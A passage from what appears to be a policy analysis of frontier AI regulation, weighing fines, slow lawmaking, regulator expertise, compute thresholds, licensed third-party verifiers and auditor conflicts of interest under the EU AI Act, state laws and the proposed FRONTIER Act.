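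The third advantage is punishment, which depends heavily on the size of the fine. For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 20 minutes of that developer's revenue. The fine under the FRONTIER Act also starts at $1 million but applies again every day the violation continues, so a company that held out for a year would owe $365 million. For a developer this rich, the main effect of a single fixed fine is bad publicity, which a voluntary scheme can also produce.

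### Slow rules, scarce experts and high costs

Laws take years to write, while labs replace their best models every few months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2026. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, officials would have up to 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Together, these periods add up to about a year and a half, plus the time it takes to license the first verifier.

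A slow law can also fail to cover the problem that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to slow down or shut down after a serious incident. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It probably wouldn't have applied to the break-in, which started inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

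Governments also need people who can understand what developers send them, and Musk doubted that officials could. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and they now have answers from more than 30 companies to read. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has questioned whether US agencies have the necessary expertise. Hiring outside experts, as Article 92 allows, would help, but the Commission would be competing for them with the labs, which need the same people for their own tests.

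Industry usually objects to the cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on the same panel that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind.

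The objection is weaker for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have written similar rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these already amount to a national standard in practice, though Levi and colleagues still call the state laws a patchwork. The thresholds also spare small developers, since a start-up is unlikely to spend $1 billion on AI in three years, let alone the $10 billion that would require a licensed verifier. The EU's fines are harsher on small companies, because €15 million is more than 3% of turnover for any developer with turnover below €500 million.

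Thresholds can miss dangerous models built by small or efficient developers. A company that distilled a rival's model might get many of its abilities while staying below 10²⁶ operations, because the count would probably exclude the computing used to train the original. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training keeps getting more efficient, increasingly capable models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could change it to cover them.

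### Requiring a test without choosing the tester

Some of these weaknesses shrink if the law requires an outside check but lets the developer choose who does it. The EU's code, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all do this in different ways. The state then doesn't have to employ every expert, and testers can change their methods without waiting for a new law.

King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, expects them to compete and improve their methods, and expects the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice.

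Auditors might compete by being lenient, because the developer chooses which one to hire. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that lawmakers there were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act forbids tying an auditor's payment to its findings, but it doesn't stop a company from switching auditors the following year.

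The risk of losing a licence should discourage the worst verifiers, but it may be the only serious penalty they face. The bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the bill's protection is so broad that a verifier that was merely careless would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits.

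There is also a gap between a critical report and an emergency order. Suppose a verifier finds that a lab's test environments are badly isolated, but no catastrophe is imminent. The lab has to reply and send the Commerce Department the verifier's opinion on whether the reply is good enough. It could then continue without fixing the problem, unless the later regulations require a fix. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such problems earlier. The nuclear power regulator has that ability, and little changed at Peach Bottom after INPO's findings until the regulator used it.

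A better version would keep the licences but follow Brundage's rule for paid audits, under which developers pay for verifiers that the government assigns. This would not answer Schruers' objection that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures. He suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, though they can take years to agree on standards. In the meantime, rival labs could contribute tests for the verifiers to run, without seeing each other's unreleased models.
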